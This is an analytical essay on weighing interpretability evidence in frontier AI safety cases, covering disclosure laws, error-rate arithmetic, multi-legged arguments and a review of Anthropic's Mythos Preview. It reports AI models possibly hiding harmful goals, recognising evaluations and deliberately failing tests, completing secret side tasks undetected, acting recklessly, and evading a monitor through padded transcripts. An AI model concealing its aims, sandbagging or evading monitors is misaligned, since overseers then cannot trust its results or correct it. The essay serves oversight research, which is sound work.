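American state laws mostly require developers to disclose what they do. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe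 and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 does not give the state a general right to examine a model, so it mainly supports checks of documents. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a developer announced that its probes had ruled out deception while knowing they missed most of it, the state might have a case. The exception would probably protect a developer that honestly overrated its tools.

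New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Illinois goes further and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The value of these audits for interpretability will depend on what auditors examine. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran its probes on schedule, as it had committed to do in its framework, without checking whether the probes work. This would be like a financial auditor checking that a company followed its procedure for counting stock without counting any of the stock.

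None of these laws specifies how much weight an assessor should give interpretability evidence compared with behavioural evidence. The EU code comes closest to a standard because it calls for evaluations that measure what they are supposed to measure, apply outside the test, and give the same result when repeated. A regulator could use those requirements to ask for a probe's error rates, evidence that they hold for the model under review, and a chance to rerun the probe.

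## Combining the evidence and limiting what interpretability can decide

An assessor who knows a method's error rates can calculate how much a clean result should change their view of a model. The calculation is simple, but the answer depends mostly on the miss rate, which developers rarely know. A similar calculation shows how much a second line of evidence adds, and why several clean results may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

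### The weight of a null result

Let *p* be the chance that the model has the fault before anyone runs the test, *m* the method's miss rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. A faulty model gets a clear result with probability *m*, and a sound model gets one with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that a model with a clear result has the fault is therefore

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

Suppose that *p* is 10%, *m* is 30% and *f* is 5%. The chance of the fault after a clear result is

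0.03 / (0.03 + 0.855) ≈ 3.4%.

That is a useful reduction. But if the miss rate is actually 80%, the chance falls only to 8.6%, and the assessor has learned very little. The false-alarm rate matters much less. With the miss rate still at 30%, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the chance only from 3.4% to 4.0%.

The same formula is simpler in odds:

odds after a clear result = odds before × *m* / (1 − *f*).

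A clear result multiplies the odds of a fault by about 0.32 if the miss rate is 30%, and by 0.84 if it is 80%. If *m* equals 1 − *f*, the multiplier is 1, because faulty and sound models pass equally often.

People will disagree about *p*, the starting chance, because nobody has a record of how often frontier models turn out to have hidden harmful goals. The multiplier doesn't depend on *p*, so a developer could report the multiplier and the tests behind it, and let each assessor choose *p*.

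When the miss rate is unknown, an assessor can work backwards from the decision. Suppose they put the chance of the fault at 10% before the test and will accept at most 5% after a clear result. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a clear result meets that limit only if the miss rate is at most 45%. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would have to find six out of six planted faults. This is a modest demand, but finding them helps only if they are about as hard to find as natural faults.

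### When a second leg helps

Suppose the developer adds a second argument leg with the same error rates, such as a behavioural audit, and it also finds nothing. If the two legs fail independently, a faulty model passes both 9% of the time and a sound model about 90% of the time, which lowers the chance of the fault to 1.1%.

But some faulty models might defeat both legs for the same reason. Suppose 20% of them do, while each leg still misses 30% of faulty models overall. Each leg must then miss 12.5% of the remaining faulty models, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. The chance that a faulty model passes both is

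0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 21%,

and the chance of the fault after two clear results is about 2.5%. The remaining risk is more than twice as high as with independent legs, even though each leg has exactly the same error rates as before.

More legs cannot get round this. If a share *c* of faulty models defeats every leg, then the chance that a faulty model passes them all is at least *c*, however many there are. The chance that a sound model passes them all is at most 1. So

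odds after / odds before ≥ *c*,

which means that clear results from every leg can cut the odds of the fault by at most a factor of 1/*c*. When *c* is 20%, the limit is a factor of five, and a starting chance of 10% can never fall below about 2.2%. To bring it below 1%, *c* would have to be under about 9%.

In the example, adding a third leg with the same error rates leaves the chance at 2.5%, and adding a fourth raises it slightly, to 2.7%. Each leg gives a false alarm for 5% of sound models. If models that defeat every leg never set off an alarm, a long run of clear results becomes some evidence that the model is one of them.

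At least three common causes of failure could affect a case that combines interpretability with behavioural tests:

- Two detectors trained on the same examples of deception will probably both miss a kind of deception that the examples left out.
- A fault that the developer's staff never thought of may be absent from every test they design.
- Evaluation awareness could hide a harmful goal from behavioural tests and interpretability tools alike.

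Uncertainty about the error rates can also link the legs. Suppose an assessor thinks the miss rate is equally likely to be 30% or 80%, depending on whether planted faults resemble natural ones. If the two legs' miss rates were uncertain independently, two clear results would lower the chance of the fault to 3.6%. If both legs have the same unknown miss rate, the chance is 4.3%.

A developer can measure part of this overlap. Suppose it runs both legs on the same 20 models with planted faults, and each leg misses six. If the legs were independent, both would miss about two of the same models. If both miss four of the same models, the joint miss rate is 20%, and the safety case should report that figure. Reporting only the separate miss rates of 30% would make the combination look better than it is.

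### Multi-legged arguments in safety engineering

Safety engineers studied this problem long before AI developers faced it. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled a two-legged argument that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg is thousands of tests with no failures, and the other is verification that the software matches its specification. The tests depend on an oracle, the procedure that judges whether each output was right. An engineer who misunderstands what the system is for could get both the oracle and the specification wrong.

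In one of their examples, each leg alone left a 12% doubt about the claim. The two together left 4.5%, which is lower than either alone but higher than the 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would give. The overlap between doubts can matter more than their size. In another example, an expert sees a 20% chance that the specification is wrong and trusts the verification process completely. If the oracle would still be right whenever the specification was wrong, two clean legs leave a doubt of about 0.02%. If the oracle would be wrong as well, they leave 9.8%, more than 400 times as much.

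Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which good news lowered confidence. A hypothetical expert was 99.6% confident in the claim at first, but only 67% confident after learning that the system had passed 17,921 tests without a failure. The expert's prior beliefs implied that the system would probably fail about seven of those tests, so a perfect record suggested that the oracle was missing failures. The expert's estimate of the chance that the oracle was faulty rose from under 1% to 47%. The researchers took no position on whether real experts would hold such beliefs.

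Something similar could easily happen with a probe. A working probe with a 1% false-alarm rate should flag about 200 of 20,000 honest transcripts. If it flags none, the assessor should first suspect the threshold or the software.

British regulators have long asked for more than one leg. Littlewood and Wright cite a defence standard that suggested basing one leg on logical proof and the other on statistical testing. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation makes a similar demand when a plant's safety depends heavily on software. The supplier must show "production excellence", meaning it designed, wrote and tested the software to a high standard. Separately, a team with no part in producing the software must check the finished product and review the testing, which is called independent confidence-building.

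The precedent fits AI imperfectly, because engineers can check nuclear protection software against a written specification and no such specification exists for a language model's activations. The requirement for a separate team applies better, as long as that team uses its own tests. A second team that reruns the developer's tests may catch the developer's mistakes, but if the model recognises those tests, both teams will get misleading results.

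The nuclear industry also treats good and bad results differently. Littlewood and Wright note that a failure during testing would be unacceptable there, whatever the statistics implied about the system's overall reliability. An assessor who investigates every credible alarm but gives little weight to the absence of alarms follows a similar practice.

### Assurance 2.0 and its application to AI

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a broader method for judging safety cases. First, the developer builds a logically sound argument from evidence to the top claim. People then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument. Finally, somebody has to decide whether the risk posed by any remaining doubts, called residual doubts, is acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to part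 of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

A clean result from a deception probe could face three kinds of defeater, or reasons to doubt the argument built on it. A transcript in which the model plainly lied would contradict the claim that the model is honest. Wrong labels in the probe's training data would undermine the evidence. The third kind challenges the step from evidence to claim, because even a probe that works perfectly could not detect a goal that was inactive during the tests.

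Assurance 2.0 also separates how likely a claim is from how much the evidence contributed to that likelihood. Barrett and colleagues point out that a claim may look probable after a test only because it looked probable beforehand. One way to measure the contribution is to divide the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. For a null result, this ratio is (1 − *f*) / *m*, the inverse of the multiplier above, so this method also needs a miss rate.

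It is much harder to use the numbers to work out how confident to be in the top claim. Barrett and colleagues examined the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. The argument had seven components, including the evidence for each step and the assumptions behind it. To be 95% confident in the claim, an assessor would need to be about 99.3% confident in every component. With 95% confidence in each, they could be only about 70% confident in the claim. A full safety case would have many more components. An interpretability finding that nobody outside the company has repeated is very unlikely to warrant 99.3% confidence.

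Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend general use of the two formulas that Barrett and his co-authors used, because they give very low confidence in large arguments whatever their structure. They still consider the formulas appropriate for some kinds of argument. Their new method depends on how the parts of an argument relate. If two legs of an argument independently support the same claim, the assessor multiplies the doubts, so doubts of 5% and 10% give a combined doubt of 0.5%.

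The assessor must then allow for the chance that the legs are not independent. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an assessor who is 90% confident that the legs are diverse and independent multiplies the combined confidence of 99.5% by 90% and gets 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from the better leg alone, so adding the second leg has not helped. When nobody can justify independence, they suggest the more cautious approach of counting only the stronger leg. That rule suits most interpretability evidence today, and a regulator can apply it without a statistician.

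Feakins and colleagues object mainly to what AI safety cases leave out, which better arithmetic would not fix. AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing the method's record in other industries. But those industries also identify hazards early, remove the ones they can, reduce the rest, and make a named person responsible for accepting the remaining risk. If AI developers write safety cases without adopting these practices, the record in other industries gives little reason to trust those cases.

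Feakins and colleagues sketch an example argument about deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. They call for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Interpretability appears once, as evidence that the model showed awareness of being evaluated in fewer than X% of examples, with X left blank because the argument is a template. Even if X were low, the developer would still have to say how often its method misses such awareness.

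### A procedure for assessors

An assessor can turn the four conditions (independent legs, measured error rates, a confidence discount and outside replication) into seven steps. Steps without a named source are original suggestions.

1. The developer lists each interpretability finding, the claim it supports and the assumptions behind it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose such a list for tests of dangerous capabilities. Outside experts would review the developer's reasons for each assumption, and development would stop if those reasons were inadequate. Applying the idea to interpretability is an extension of their proposal.
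2. Challengers inside and outside the company look for defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend both, because people who write a safety case want it to succeed. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch.
3. The assessor calculates the multiplier *m* / (1 − *f*) from tests on known cases. If the developer has not measured the miss rate, the assessor sets the multiplier to 1 and gives the null result no weight. An alarm still leads to an investigation.
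4. The assessor applies a confidence discount for whatever the method leaves unexplained or untested.
5. The developer names the common causes that could defeat more than one leg and argues that the legs are independent. If the argument fails, the assessor follows Bloomfield and Rushby's cautious rule and counts only the stronger leg.
6. A third party repeats the finding on the model that the safety case covers. The nuclear regulator's demand for independent checks of the finished software is the closest precedent. Until this happens, the finding is unverified.
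7. The assessor runs a removal test: strike out every unverified interpretability finding and ask whether the conclusion still stands. If it does not, the assessor rejects the claim or approves a narrower one.

The discount needs the most judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study how to make cautious claims from an expert's uncertain judgement, and the same approach works for a miss rate. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the miss rate is no higher than 30%. To be cautious, they can assume that the method misses everything in the remaining 10% of cases. The working miss rate is then

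0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 100% = 37%.

Assessors should discount the evidence further if natural faults are more likely than planted ones to lie in parts of the model that the method cannot read. Suppose the method finds 70% of the faults it can read, but the assessor thinks a natural fault has only a 50% chance of being readable. The method would then find 35% of natural faults and miss 65%, so a clear result would lower the chance of the fault from 10% to only about 7%.

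No published measurement gives that 50% figure. The share of a model's activations that a tool can reconstruct can't be used instead, because a harmful plan might occupy only a tiny part of those activations. An assessor should therefore try several plausible values. If the decision changes from one to another, the finding is too uncertain to decide the case.

The removal test applies to the subclaims in a safety case as well as to its top-level claim. A developer might have ample evidence that a model is safe overall, yet rely entirely on one unverified probe as evidence that it behaves honestly when nobody is watching. Assessors can also remove all the evidence that a single problem would undermine. For example, they can suppose that the model recognises every artificial test, remove the evidence this would undermine, and examine what is left.

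A finding that has passed the first six steps stays in the safety case, so the test does not permanently prevent interpretability evidence from deciding the outcome. The test gives developers a reason to measure their miss rates and let outsiders repeat their work.

### The procedure applied to Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of the procedure because it uses interpretability sparingly and describes many of its own weaknesses. Interpretability supports the argument in two places, through reassurance from work on earlier models and through steering that suppressed signs of evaluation awareness. The update gives no miss rate for either and reports no outside replication. Regulators following the procedure would therefore treat both as unverified and give their null results no weight.

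Removing the work on earlier models does not affect the safety case, but removing the steering evidence does, because Anthropic relies on steering to check for evaluation awareness in extreme or hostile situations that rarely arise in real use inside the company. An assessor should limit the claim to ordinary use and ask Anthropic to measure how often steering exposes a model that behaves well only during tests.

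The overall rating of "very low" would probably hold without the interpretability evidence, since it rests mainly on real use, monitoring, training records and tests of covert abilities. Whether those other sources of evidence are independent is a separate question.

Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as "often independent", but several could weaken together if Mythos Preview recognises every artificial test. The alignment audit would lose most of its value, and so would some of the tests of covert abilities. Anthropic says the model can probably tell that its tests with secret side tasks are evaluations, so the company cannot rule out that the model failed them deliberately. Real use and monitoring would still provide valuable evidence, since the most worrying behaviour of early versions was found in real use rather than in the evaluation suite. But they could also miss a goal that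 appears only in unusual conditions.

The error that let scoring code see the model's written reasoning is another common cause, because it affects several lines of evidence that look separate in the report. It occurred in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic does not know how much this affected the model, but says it may have changed how well the model keeps secrets or reasons without writing its thoughts down. Audits and monitors that read this reasoning could therefore both be less reliable. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6, which weakens the argument that earlier models showed no warning signs.

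Behavioural evidence needs scrutiny too. One of Anthropic's monitors caught 87% of the attacks in a difficult benchmark. When researchers put 200,000 tokens of harmless text before each attack and another 200,000 after it, the monitor caught 32%. Anthropic notes that this padded test is less like real use, where the monitor checks a transcript many times. Still, an assessor who demanded error rates only for interpretability would miss such weaknesses.

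Some of Anthropic's practices would count in its favour. It says it does not train directly against its audits or monitors. When they reveal a problem, staff develop the fix using a separate test and train the model on data that differs from both, so that the original audit remains a fair check. After early versions took reckless actions in internal use, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised such behaviour. This is closer to what Feakins and colleagues want than a single round of testing before release.

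### Objections

Many safety engineers distrust this kind of arithmetic. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods for judging confidence and only one had a positive view. In their own experiment, they had language models estimate the chance that each of several defeaters would hold. The estimated chance that a model schemes and gets past fine-tuning was 19%, and it varied little over ten runs. That consistency can make the estimate look more reliable than it is, because it shows only that the procedure is repeatable.

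Vague words have caused trouble too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. They also discuss the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk while engineers had serious concerns about the seals. An assessor can guard against both mistakes by publishing ranges and the point at which the decision would change. Critics can dispute a statement such as "this case fails if the miss rate exceeds 45%" more directly than "we are further reassured", and it is a weaker claim than a final probability of 3.4%.

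The procedure might also penalise developers that disclose more. If the chance of the fault starts at 10%, a developer that runs the method with a 30% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has an 11.5% chance of an alarm, which would raise the chance of the fault to 61%. If there is no alarm, the chance of the fault falls to 3.4%. For a developer that does not run the method, it stays at 10%.

Whether a developer benefits from searching depends on the regulator's limit. If the regulator accepts anything below 15%, a developer that never searches always passes, and searching only adds a risk of failing. If the limit is 5%, searching raises the chance of passing from zero to 88.5%. A regulator with a lenient limit should therefore require every developer to search. It should also make clear that a weak null result will not count against a developer that describes it honestly. Under the removal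 test, the case is then judged as if the result were absent.

The hardest objection is that behavioural evidence may weaken as models get better at hiding their aims. In one test, Mythos Preview completed about 3.8% of the secret side tasks without detection while reasoning at length. That rate is still low, but earlier models had managed almost none. If behavioural evidence becomes too weak, every safety case will depend on interpretability and fail the removal test.

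Suppose behavioural tests come to miss the fault 90% of the time, while independent interpretability evidence still misses it 30% of the time. If neither found the fault, the chance that it exists would fall from 10% to 3.2%. The behavioural result alone would lower it only to 9.5%. A regulator with a limit of 5% would be relying almost entirely on the interpretability evidence, and dropping the removal test would not make that evidence more reliable.

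The developer would have two sound options. It could get the interpretability finding verified by measuring the method's miss rate on models that are good at concealment and having outsiders successfully replicate the finding. Or it could make a narrower claim and support it with evidence that does not depend on knowing the model's aims, such as tests showing that the developer's safeguards would contain a hostile model. The second option might require giving the model less access, keeping people in charge of important actions, or delaying its release. If the developer can do neither, the assessor should refuse approval, even if the model may well be safe.
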